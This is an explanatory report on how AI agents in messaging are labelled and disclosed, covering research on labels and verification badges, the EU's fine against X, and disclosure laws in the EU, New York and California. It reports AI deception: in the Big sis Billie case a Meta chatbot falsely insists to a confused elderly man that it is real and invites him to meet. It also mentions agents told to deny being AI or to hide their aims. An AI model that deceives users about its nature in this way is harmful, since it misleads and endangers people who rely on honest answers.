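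The first experiment, with 1,786 people, presented the bot as either "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". The second, with 2,611 people, added "Alex (AI Moderator)" and "Alex (AI Participant)". These are the results of the second experiment:

| Name shown | Average number of different arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |
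| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |

When "AI" was added, people made slightly fewer arguments if the bot was a moderator and slightly more if it was a participant. Neither difference was statistically significant in the analysis of arguments per person. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, so although it shows that the label didn't cancel the bot's influence, it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Vuk and colleagues confirmed that participants had noticed new arguments, but this doesn't show that they had noticed the word "AI".

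Being a moderator mattered more than being an AI, at least when the name didn't mention AI. In both experiments, Alex prompted more arguments as a moderator than as a participant. The moderator's messages also had an orange background, which may have contributed to the difference.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same for persuasion. Their bot moved people's opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. They could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages about public policy. The 1,601 American participants were about equally persuaded whether they believed an AI wrote the message, believed a human expert wrote it, or saw no author.

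The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did respond differently. They saw the AI label and also read the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they rated the bot as colder and its methods as more manipulative. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the bot's aim from the effect of learning that it was told to hide that aim.

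A machine label helps people classify an agent, but doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. A customer who sees BOT beside a furniture shop's name knows that software is writing, but may not know that the shop has told it to discourage refunds. When an agent has a goal that the user might not share, the operator needs to state it separately.

### How labels change the view of everything else

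Like widely followed naming rules, reliable labels can make users less suspicious of accounts that lack them. Unlabeled accounts are likely to include agents whose operators deliberately avoided a label.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) measured this side effect with pictures. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with pictures that AI had made or altered. Some participants saw no labels. The others saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Everyone rated whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

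The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the labelled pictures by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. These effects are so similar that people seem to have treated both labels as a general warning. Belief in the unlabelled pictures probably rose, but only by about a fifth as much (0.057 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100).

The rise was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief rose by 0.024 for the photographs, which is an improvement, since they were real. It rose by 0.011 for the AI pictures, too little to distinguish from chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the two rises differ. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most important harm, which is that people trust unlabelled machines more.

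*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, that had similar results. Labelling only some of the AI pictures made unlabelled content seem more authentic. It also made people less willing to believe labelled posts whose claims were true.

Participants in these experiments judged whether a picture was authentic, and judging whether a correspondent is human may work differently. A small effect on each item could still add up in an inbox, where unlabelled accounts far outnumber labelled ones.

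Platforms could respond by labelling people as well. Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for marking human-made content alongside AI content. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding "Verified" labels to some news headlines removed the extra trust in the unmarked ones. Readers would then be unsure about an account with neither label instead of assuming it was human. But the platform would have to verify who is human, which is much harder than labelling bots that register as bots. A person who passes the check could also still let an agent write the messages.

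### The cost to operators

Companies object that telling customers they are dealing with a machine will reduce trust and sales. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or an employee. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were bots sold as much as skilled employees. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought the same bot was less knowledgeable.

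That result is old and comes from unsolicited phone calls, which people are quick to end. Luo and colleagues also found that the loss was smaller among customers who had used chatbots before, and far more people have used them now. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 2026 experiment, the AI label changed warmth towards the bot by less than 5.2 points out of 100 and didn't make the bot seem noticeably more manipulative.

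This newer result doesn't fully address the companies' concerns. Nearly everyone in the experiment knew that the bot was an AI even without a label, so the label added little information. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a customer can ignore an agent or leave at once. The result shows that a label does little harm when people already know they are talking to an AI.

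Research on AI labels for written content is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that labels commonly made content less persuasive, though some studies found little or no reduction. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of British adults judged an article less accurate when it had an AI label, but that the label had limited effects beyond this. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which labels reduced readers' trust in news and detailed labels also reduced their willingness to subscribe.

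A label may reduce trust more in an inbox than on a separate screen. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles and said that AI had written some of them. Describing profiles as AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. An inbox also mixes human and AI writing. However, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a later study by Li and Yang in which an AI label made no significant difference for either human or AI writing.

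If a label does cause a large loss of sales, some customers had probably been buying because they thought a person was advising them. The company can't fairly count those sales as a benefit of leaving the label off, because they depended on the customers' mistake.

Others may simply underrate machines, as Luo's customers apparently did. An operator that labels its agent then loses customers to a competitor that doesn't. This is a good argument for having the platform label every agent it knows about, so that companies aren't put at a disadvantage for following the rules.

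## Verification badges and what users take them to mean

The furniture shop may have a check mark beside its name in the customer's inbox, which most likely means the platform has confirmed that the account belongs to the real shop. This helps protect the customer from an impostor who asks for a second payment for the sofa. But the customer can't use the mark to tell whether the owner or the AI agent is writing, because it stays in place when the agent takes over.

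People often describe verified accounts as "real", and a real shop is easy to confuse with a real person.

### What a badge can show

Platforms award badges for several reasons and often use much the same check mark for all of them.

| What the platform has confirmed | Example | Could an agent be writing? |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder's identity | Meta Verified, which requires a government ID | Yes, if the holder lets it |
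| Control of a brand or public body | The gold and gray checks on Twitter, now X | Yes, if the organisation uses one |
| Payment | X's blue check | Yes, if somebody pays |
| Review of an app | A mark for agents that have passed a platform's review | Yes, almost by definition |
| A human presence | Facebook Verified, which requires a video selfie | Not during the selfie, if the check works |

An AI agent's operator can honestly obtain a badge for identity, a brand or payment, because none of those checks concerns how the account's messages are written. Users can infer from a reviewed-app badge that software is involved, but only if they know that the platform reserves the badge for apps. Only a check for human presence is meant to distinguish people from machines.

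Twitter's blue check began as proof of identity and became mainly proof of payment. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2009, when Twitter decided that removing impostors after they appeared wasn't enough. The company gave the check to well-known accounts that could prove who ran them, for example with a driver's licence. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, anyone in the US could buy a check for $8 a month without proving their identity. Someone soon bought one for an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly and falsely announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account.

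Musk argued that charging for the check mark would reduce the number of bots (Powers, Gravel and colleagues, 2024, *I can say I'm John Travolta . . . but I'm not John Travolta*). A monthly fee is a serious obstacle for someone running 100,000 fake accounts, but not for a business with one agent. Twitter soon required a confirmed phone number as well. Liv, the agent that Borges added to group chats, had its own phone number, so that requirement wouldn't necessarily have kept it out.

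Even a strict identity check covers only the account, not the messages sent from it. Xiao and colleagues point out that verification was never meant to protect users after someone takes over a verified account. It also doesn't protect them when the owner hands the account to an agent.

### What people think the check mark means

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults in January 2023, about two months after Twitter began selling the check. The sample matched the US population by age, gender and race. Respondents saw a list of nine possible requirements and ticked those they thought an account had to meet to be verified, first in general and then on particular platforms.

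When asked what verification means in general, 87 per cent of respondents ticked confirmation of identity. For Twitter's blue check, 52 per cent ticked it, incorrectly. Since 57 per cent also knew that the check required payment, at least 25 people must have believed that Twitter both charged for the check and confirmed the buyer's identity.

Xiao and colleagues also report that over 80 per cent of respondents did not understand Twitter's gold check, for businesses, or its gray check, for governments. Most of these people said they didn't know what the marks meant (80 per cent for gold and 87 per cent for gray). Only about one in ten gave a wrong answer. An unfamiliar badge that people ignore is useless, but it does less harm than a familiar one that they misread.

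Xiao and colleagues' data barely support their suggestion that older and less digitally skilled people may be slightly more likely to make these mistakes. The mistake about Twitter was almost uncorrelated with both age and digital skill. When the researchers divided respondents into four groups by skill, the second-lowest group made the mistake most often (65 per cent), while the other three ranged from 46 to 48 per cent.

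Later in 2023, Powers and colleagues asked 1,600 American adults to explain in their own words how either Twitter or Facebook verified accounts. Of those asked about Twitter, 25 per cent mentioned a check of identity and 56 per cent mentioned payment. Powers and colleagues think that people had come to understand Twitter's policy better. Some probably had, but Xiao's survey gave people a list of requirements to tick, and people tick more requirements on a list than they think of unprompted. When Xiao's survey asked about verification in general, 87 per cent ticked confirming identity, but only 61 per cent mentioned it in their own definitions. The change in question may therefore explain part of the fall from 52 to 25 per cent.

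Facebook had changed its rules too, with much less publicity, opening its badge to anyone who paid and showed a government ID. Only 10 per cent of those asked about Facebook mentioned payment, and 19 per cent still thought the badge was only for notable accounts. One participant said, "I kind of blindly trust it has been adequately verified."

About 18 per cent of participants on each platform described verification as a check of details such as a phone number or email address, which they thought showed that an account belonged to a human and not a bot. Powers and colleagues asked an open question, so more people may have believed this without mentioning it. Many of Xiao's respondents also mentioned bots when they explained what a badge was for. A check mark beside an AI agent's name could therefore persuade some users that the agent is a person, although neither survey tested this.

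### Does a misread badge change what people do?

*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments, with 748 and 2,041 people, run before Twitter changed its verification policy. Neither found that a badge made people more likely to believe its owner's posts, an effect that might be expected if people overestimate what a badge means.

In the larger experiment, each participant read one invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about bacteria in soda fountains. The author's name appeared with a blue check, the words "Verified account", or no mark. Participants then said whether the tweet would change their behaviour, for example by making them more likely to avoid the restaurant. About 53 per cent of those who saw the check said they would be more likely to act on the tweet, compared with 51 per cent of those who saw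 no mark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues cite another 2019 study, by Edgerly and Vraga, in which Twitter's check had no significant effect on how credible people found a news tweet or its source.

These results don't rule out widespread misunderstanding of the badge. For one thing, many people don't notice it. Vaidya and colleagues later showed participants two versions of the tweet side by side and asked which one they had seen. Only 53 per cent of those who had seen the check picked the right version, compared with 63 per cent of those who had seen the words. Vaidya and colleagues suspect the words stood out because they were new to Twitter's users. Both figures are far below the 98 per cent who remembered Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's large banner about AI.

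People also know that a genuine account can post nonsense. When participants explained their decision about the tweet, 71 per cent cited its content and only 1.4 per cent mentioned the mark or its absence. A reader can wrongly think that Twitter has checked the ID of "The Food Critic" and still see no reason to trust the account's opinions on restaurants.

The badge should matter more when the reader has to decide which of two accounts is genuine, and an experiment by Powers and colleagues suggests that it does. Before asking about verification, they showed each participant two contradictory posts, only one of them from an account with a badge. In one version, two accounts claiming to belong to the same police department disagreed about whether there was a bomb threat downtown. In the other, two doctors disagreed about coffee. They assigned the badge to one of the two accounts at random.

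Overall, 44 per cent of participants thought the verified account was more likely to be right, 24 per cent thought the unverified one was, and 32 per cent thought it could be either. Of those who preferred one account, 65 per cent chose the one with the badge, compared with the roughly half expected if the badge had made no difference. Powers and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers as evenly distributed. The preference was stronger for the police than for the doctors, which makes sense because at most one of the two police accounts could have been the department's own.

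Drawing attention to the badge seems to strengthen its effect. About three quarters of participants favoured the verified account after they defined verification and read an invented policy for it. They may partly have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Powers and colleagues nevertheless warn that a dishonest account could gain trust by pointing to its own badge. An agent can do this by writing, "You can see from the check mark that I'm real."

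These experiments all measured how much people believed a post, not whether a badge made them think its owner was human. Vaidya's result is therefore little reassurance about a check mark beside an agent's name, because a customer can doubt everything an agent called Emma writes and still think Emma is a woman in the sales department.

### The European Commission's case against X

EU regulators have held X responsible for the gap between what its blue check means and what it appears to mean. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the misleading use of the check was one of three grounds for the fine. The others concerned X's public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data.

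The European Commission based its finding about X's check on Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the problem. X had sold a symbol that users had learned to read as proof of identity, though selling a badge doesn't by itself break the rule. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, write that X changed the meaning of the badge but not its appearance. The Commission was concerned that this could expose users to scams and manipulation.

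The 2023 surveys give this reasoning some support, although they covered Americans, not Europeans. Even by the lower estimate, 25 per cent of users still thought Twitter checked identities months after it had stopped, despite intensive news coverage and Musk's own posts about the change.

X has since negotiated with the Commission and fought the decision in court. In March 2026 it submitted proposals for changing the check, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026), but the Commission gave no details. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 16 July, covers the advertising archive and researchers' access to data but not the check. Two weeks later, Samyn and Rossetti wrote that anyone could still get the badge by paying.

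X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine. The court had not ruled by then.

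The case is relevant to any platform considering an existing badge for AI agents, even though it isn't about agents. Users will keep reading a familiar check mark the old way, and most won't see an explanation on a help page. A badge with a new meaning should therefore use a new symbol, preferably with a word beside it.

### Big sis Billie

In March 2025 a retired chef from New Jersey died after setting out to meet a woman who was in fact one of Meta's chatbots. A blue check was among the cues on his screen. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript.

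Thongbue Wongbandue, known to his friends as Bue, was 76. After a stroke in 2017, he never regained the concentration he needed to cook professionally. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Outside his family, he socialised mainly on Facebook, where he stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand.

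A chatbot called Big sis Billie was at the top of one man's Facebook Messenger inbox, just above his chats with family and friends. Its picture was a stylised image of a dark-haired young woman. Meta had launched an earlier Billie in 2023 with the face of the model Kendall Jenner and withdrawn it within a year, but kept this variant.

A blue check mark appeared next to the picture, which Meta says is meant to signal that a profile is authentic. Billie's profile was authentic in the narrow sense that Billie was Meta's own character, not an imitation. The letters "AI" appeared under the name in smaller type. The conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen.

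Bue started the conversation by typing the letter T, apparently by accident. The whole exchange is only about a thousand words long. He addressed Billie as his sister at first and wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. Billie flirted, claimed to have feelings beyond sisterly love, and suggested meeting in person. Bue asked several times whether Billie was real. Billie answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked for an address, Billie gave him one in New York, with a door code.

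Linda and their daughter Julie could not talk Bue out of the trip, and neither could the police. On the evening of 25 March he hurried off to catch a train, carrying a suitcase and with a tracking device in his jacket. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

The case shows that someone can believe they are talking to a human even when the conversation carries an AI label and an AI notice. It can't show how often this happens. It also can't show which cue misled Bue, because all the cues were on screen together and there is no way to know how he would have responded without the check. None of the messages that Horwitz quotes mentions the check, so Bue may never have noticed it. His age doesn't suggest that it influenced him either. In Powers and colleagues' experiment, only 24 per cent of people over 70 favoured the verified account, compared with 52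 per cent of those under 30.

Bue's illness also limits what the case shows about other users. A healthy person might have read the small letters or wondered about an apartment at 123 Main Street. But when the family opened his phone the next day, Linda didn't recognise the account as a machine either. She asked, "Who is this?" and Julie had to explain. Linda was distressed and reading a stranger's messages, so this isn't a fair test of the label, but it suggests that the label worked best for someone who already knew such characters existed.

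The most damaging cue was probably Billie's assurance that it was real. Bue's questions suggest that he had doubts, and a truthful answer would have reached him while he was paying attention to this point. Julie thinks it would probably have put him off. Nobody can know that, but he asked for the address only after Billie had assured him. Asking is the best precaution for any user who is unsure, whether or not they have an illness like his, and a false answer makes that precaution work against them. Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict them from telling users that they were real people.

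After Reuters asked about the standards in August 2025, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to engage in romantic role play with children and said it was revising the document. At that point it had not changed the provisions that allowed false information or romantic role play with adults. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter found Billie and other Meta characters still flirting, suggesting meetings and claiming to be real. Meta wouldn't explain why it allowed this.

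### Marking people instead of machines

If machines can have check marks, a platform could create a separate mark that only humans can get. "Proof of personhood" is the general term for methods of showing that an account belongs to a living human. Stricter versions also try to limit each person to one proof. In principle, such a scheme needn't reveal anybody's name, because it only has to show that the account holder is a person.

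Meta began a large trial of the idea in July 2026. *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) describes a free badge for users aged 18 and over. To get it, a user records a short video selfie, which Meta compares with the photos on their profile. Accounts with signs of fraud or inauthentic behaviour don't qualify, nor do Pages, the profiles that businesses use. Meta is introducing the badge in a few markets first, and it will initially appear on profiles and in Groups, Marketplace and Dating. That list doesn't include Messenger, where Bue met the chatbot Billie.

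Meta rightly justifies the badge on the grounds that AI has made profiles and messages easier to produce. But the badge's name is easy to confuse with Meta Verified, the company's paid badge, which requires a government ID matching the name and photo on the profile. When Meta introduced the paid scheme, it also let accounts keep badges they had earned under older rules. A "verified" account on Facebook may therefore belong to a celebrity verified under those rules, a subscriber who has shown an ID, or someone who has recorded a selfie. In 2025, it could also have belonged to the chatbot Billie. Few users will tell these apart, judging by how few of Powers's participants knew that Facebook had begun to charge.

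A badge for humans has to withstand more cheating than a label for machines, because many operators want their agents to pass for people and few people want to pass for a bot.

In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) of Clean Up the Internet, a British group that campaigns for identity verification on social media, doubt that a selfie is enough to verify a user. Their main objection is that Meta apparently only compares two likenesses supplied by the user, without consulting an independent source. An operator might fill a profile with AI-generated pictures of an invented face, and then generate a video of the same face. Meta hasn't explained how it would prevent this. It has also announced no limit on the number of accounts that one face can verify, so a single real person could perhaps open many accounts for agents. Babbs and Stewardson found no provision for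 repeating the check, even if the profile changes.

British law may soon make such badges more common. The Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to offer users a way to verify their identity and to let adults filter out unverified accounts. Ofcom, the regulator, consulted until 2 October 2026 on draft guidance about what counts as verification. Babbs and Stewardson think Facebook Verified would arguably meet much of this guidance despite the scheme's weaknesses, because schemes would largely be judged under the draft against the purpose the platform has set for them.

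Some people have good reasons not to get verified. A video selfie is sensitive, and Babbs and Stewardson found that Meta had published nothing about how it would handle the data. Someone who writes under a pseudonym to avoid a violent former partner may not want to give a platform their face or ID. People under 18 can't get the Facebook badge.

People without a verification badge come under more suspicion as the badge becomes more common. Suppose a user has 1,000 correspondents, of whom 100 are agents, and that no agent can get a badge. If a third of the 900 people have one, 700 accounts remain unmarked, and 14 per cent of those are agents. That is only slightly more than the 10 per cent among all correspondents, so a missing badge is very weak evidence that an account is an agent. If nine in ten people have a badge, only 190 accounts remain unmarked, and 53 per cent of those are agents.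 A missing badge is now useful evidence, but it also casts suspicion on 90 people who have done nothing wrong. A filter that removes unverified accounts would remove these people along with the agents.

A platform could reduce this harm by accepting several kinds of proof, including some that don't involve a face, and by not keeping the underlying data. It could also restrict the badge to settings where it matters a great deal that the other party is human, such as dating.

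Better checks wouldn't stop a verified person from letting an agent write their messages. Meta describes its badge as a signal that there is "a real person on the other end", but users verify once and then keep the badge wherever they go on Facebook. The selfie shows, at best, that a person was in front of the camera that day. If 30 of the 300 verified people in the first example let agents answer their messages, agents answer for one verified account in ten, even though every badge was issued correctly.

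A platform can more easily reword its badge to match the check than repeat the check before every message. Taking a selfie each time would be too much trouble for users, and a person could still take one and then paste in an agent's text. "A person verified this account in July 2026" is clumsier than "Verified", but it doesn't imply anything about who wrote a particular message. When an agent sends messages through the platform's official interface, the platform can also identify those messages and label each one as sent by a machine, whatever badge the account holder has.

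## Disclosure over a long conversation, and what the law requires

Many agents identify themselves as AI only once, in a notice at the start of a chat. A user who reads the notice in the morning may forget by evening, or after a month of daily chats, that they are talking to an AI, even if nobody has lied to them.

### How awareness fades

The simplest reason an opening notice goes out of view is that new messages push it up the screen. On a phone, a few messages are enough, as happened in Bue's chat with Big sis Billie.

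A label in a fixed position doesn't scroll away, but people respond less to something they see repeatedly. Psychologists call this habituation, and most of the evidence concerns security warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that used brain scans to measure people's responses to repeated warnings. The response weakened by the second showing and fell further with each repetition. Habituation was stronger for security warnings than for ordinary software.

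People who get used to ignoring warnings in one place may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. A user could therefore skip even the first notice about an agent because it looks like the cookie banners they have dismissed for years.

The strength of habituation is less certain. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) includes a study in which Busse and colleagues tried to replicate earlier work on habituation to security warnings. They apparently did not reproduce the original result, but they had added a payment and used a different statistical test, so the two studies may not be comparable.

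A weaker brain response to a repeated label also doesn't prove that people have lost the information. Experienced drivers hardly look at stop signs but still stop. A BOT label may work the same way if users can take it in at a glance when they wonder who is writing. The brain scans can't show whether people who have seen a label five hundred times still classify the account correctly.

Users can also forget who told them something, which is a failure of source memory. Otto's user may remember that the clinic closes at four but not whether Otto or Ana said so. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. This finding concerns people's own work, so it is only indirect evidence about messages from others. Separate threads may help people remember who said what, while a group chat that includes both friends and agents probably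 makes it harder.

A user can therefore know that Otto is a machine and still repeat Otto's mistake as something a friend said. A label can't prevent this once the user has put the phone down, but it can help them check later if the app also shows it in search results and on quoted messages.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | When it reaches the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | Before or with the agent's first message | It scrolls away |
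| Label always in view | Whenever the user looks at it | It becomes familiar |
| Periodic reminder | At fixed intervals | It interrupts, and users learn to dismiss it |
| Truthful answer | When the user asks | Users who have no doubts don't ask |

Nobody seems to have tested these four remedies against each other in a long conversation. The nearest comparison comes from web browsers. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites an experiment in which 79 per cent of people turned back when a warning blocked the page until they made a choice, compared with 13 per cent when the warning appeared alongside the content. It also cites a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, which found that they protected users from malicious websites. Warnings can apparently keep working at a large scale if they make people stop and decide.

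These figures support using reminders that interrupt the conversation rather than labels that sit beside it. But a browser warning gives people a reason to turn back, whereas a reminder that an agent is an AI usually leaves them nothing to decide, so they can dismiss it and carry on. The 79 per cent also covers only whether people heeded a warning when it appeared, so it doesn't show how many remembered it hours later.

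People habituate to reminders too. Someone who talks to an agent for seven hours a day, with a notice at the start and every three hours after, will see 21 notices a week. Changing the notices' appearance may help. The brain-scan study recommended this for security warnings, and *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) describes a study by Kim and Wogalter that reached the same conclusion about workplace safety signs. Unchanging signs failed to keep people's attention in the long term.

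This advice conflicts with the case for standard labels. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend using the same visual indicator across a provider's services, because people then recognise it more easily. A designer can follow both by keeping the label constant and varying the reminders. Users consult the label when they need it, so it should look the same everywhere, while a reminder has to attract the attention of someone who isn't looking for it.

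### Can reminders do harm?

The main objection to reminders is that they may distress people who have grown attached to an agent. *Remini* (2025), which presents a chatbot that helps loved ones share memories, cites research on the companion chatbot Replika. According to that research, an agent that imitates human conversation without real empathy can make users too dependent on it and distress them further when they eventually run into its limits. A scheduled reminder could bring on that distress at a bad moment. Someone confiding in an agent because everyone they know is asleep may take "You are not communicating with a human" to mean that nobody is listening.

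Supporters of reminders reply that attachment is the reason to have them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people can know something is an AI and still start to treat it as human. He thinks an interruption checks this process before feelings develop. The Replika research offers some support, because if distress comes from discovering an agent's limits late, hearing about them early and often may be better for users.

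Neither side has shown what a reminder does to an attached user. Bores's argument also assumes that repeating a fact people already know will change how they feel, which there is some reason to doubt. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label hardly changed people's warmth towards a bot that nearly all of them recognised as AI anyway. Those people had only just met the bot, so the result doesn't show what happens after months of daily conversation.

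A gentler option is to put the reminder in the agent's own messages. Remini, a chatbot that people call with bot commands in a Telegram group, makes remarks such as "I have been enjoying wandering my virtual garden!" These remind people that it is artificial without a warning banner. Some participants wanted the chatbot to behave more like a human, though not all felt comfortable treating it as a human-like partner. However, the remark is weak disclosure because a person who plays a gardening game could also write it. It can supplement a plain statement that the agent is artificial, but not replace one.

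### Answering "are you human?"

A truthful answer to "Are you an AI?" reaches users when they are unsure and paying attention. It needs no timer and doesn't interrupt anyone who hasn't asked. Yan's agents had instructions to deny being AI, and Billie insisted on being real, so operators can't assume that an agent playing a character will answer truthfully. They need to give it a rule that requires a truthful answer and overrides the character, and test that rule with different wordings of the question.

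The European Commission's guidelines require an agent to disclose what it is when a user asks directly, and also when the conversation suggests that the user is probably confused about this. The second requirement is harder to build, but it covers people who never think to ask. A user who invites an agent for coffee, or apologises for waking it, may have misunderstood what it is, or may be joking or being polite. The agent will therefore sometimes correct people who already know, but a reply such as "I'm an AI, so you can write at any hour" barely inconveniences them.

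The answer stops being true when a person takes over under the same name, so the furniture shop's owner needs to announce the change.

The answer "I'm a person" is weak evidence that the sender is human, because a dishonest operator's agent will say the same thing. A rule requiring truthful answers therefore protects people only when the agent's operator obeys it.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider of the agent that answers the furniture shop's customers is probably Meta, not the shop.

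The duty to give an AI notice has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems that were already on the market. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but it did not postpone the notice duty. Some companies may have confused the two dates.

The European Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, explain what counts as disclosure. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Under the guidelines, a provider can't rely on a statement in the terms and conditions, a general line such as "Services on this website use AI", or a vague word such as "assistant". An agent called Calendar Assistant would therefore need more than its name. The guidelines recommend placing a notice near the box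 where the user types, which would also keep it from scrolling away.

Each person must get the information by their first interaction. In a group chat, an announcement that only the original members saw would not be enough for someone who joins later and then talks to the agent.

The guidelines are less clear about how often to repeat the notice. They say that one prominent notice before a person's first interaction is "likely to suffice" in most cases, but elsewhere they call for a notice at least at the start of each interactive session. Under the guidelines, AI agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when the agent asks for authorisation. A provider that repeats the notice whenever a user returns and at those key steps will satisfy all these passages.

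Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health and financial advice, conversations with children or elderly people, and AI companions to which users may become attached. The guidelines set no interval and warn providers that too many notices can cause "banner blindness".

Providers don't have to disclose that people are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission wants this exception to cover only cases where almost no doubt remains. It covers a coding assistant open only to professional developers and an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers may take for a person's. A human profile picture also makes the exception harder to claim.

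A strict reading of this exception fits the evidence. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised a polished campaign bot, but Yan's participants did barely better than chance at recognising agents that wrote casually. A provider that tested only polished agents could easily conclude that its AI was obvious.

The furniture shop can write its own replies, approve AI drafts or let the agent answer, so one conversation can mix human and AI messages. The guidelines require disclosure for the messages the AI produces, unless a human acting as the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent them. The owner can therefore send a checked draft without a notice, but the agent can't answer alone without one, even if a person is available to step in.

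A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### New York, California and Maine

New York has the most precise timetable. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to give users a clear and conspicuous notice that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must come at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. An operator who worries about interrupting a distressed user can give a reminder early, but this section has no exception for delaying it.

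The rule covers few of the agents in an ordinary inbox. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, it excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, internal purposes or employee productivity, and those used primarily for research or technical assistance. The furniture shop's agent would be exempt, and Otto probably would be too. According to another law firm, Manatt, in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't currently sue under the law.

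California has separate laws for bots and companion chatbots. LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) summarises the bot law, which prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and so sell something or influence a vote. An operator who forgets to label an agent therefore doesn't break the law. The law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the activity is automated, so a shop whose owner writes half the messages could argue that its account isn't a bot.

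California's AB 410 would have closed much of this gap. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required bots to identify themselves before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked whether they were human. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it that August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

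The companion law, SB 243 of 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise believe that they were talking to a human. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version would have required these reminders for all users, according to another analysis for the Legislature. Amendments limited them to users known to be minors and weakened the bill in other ways, which led some supporters to withdraw their support.

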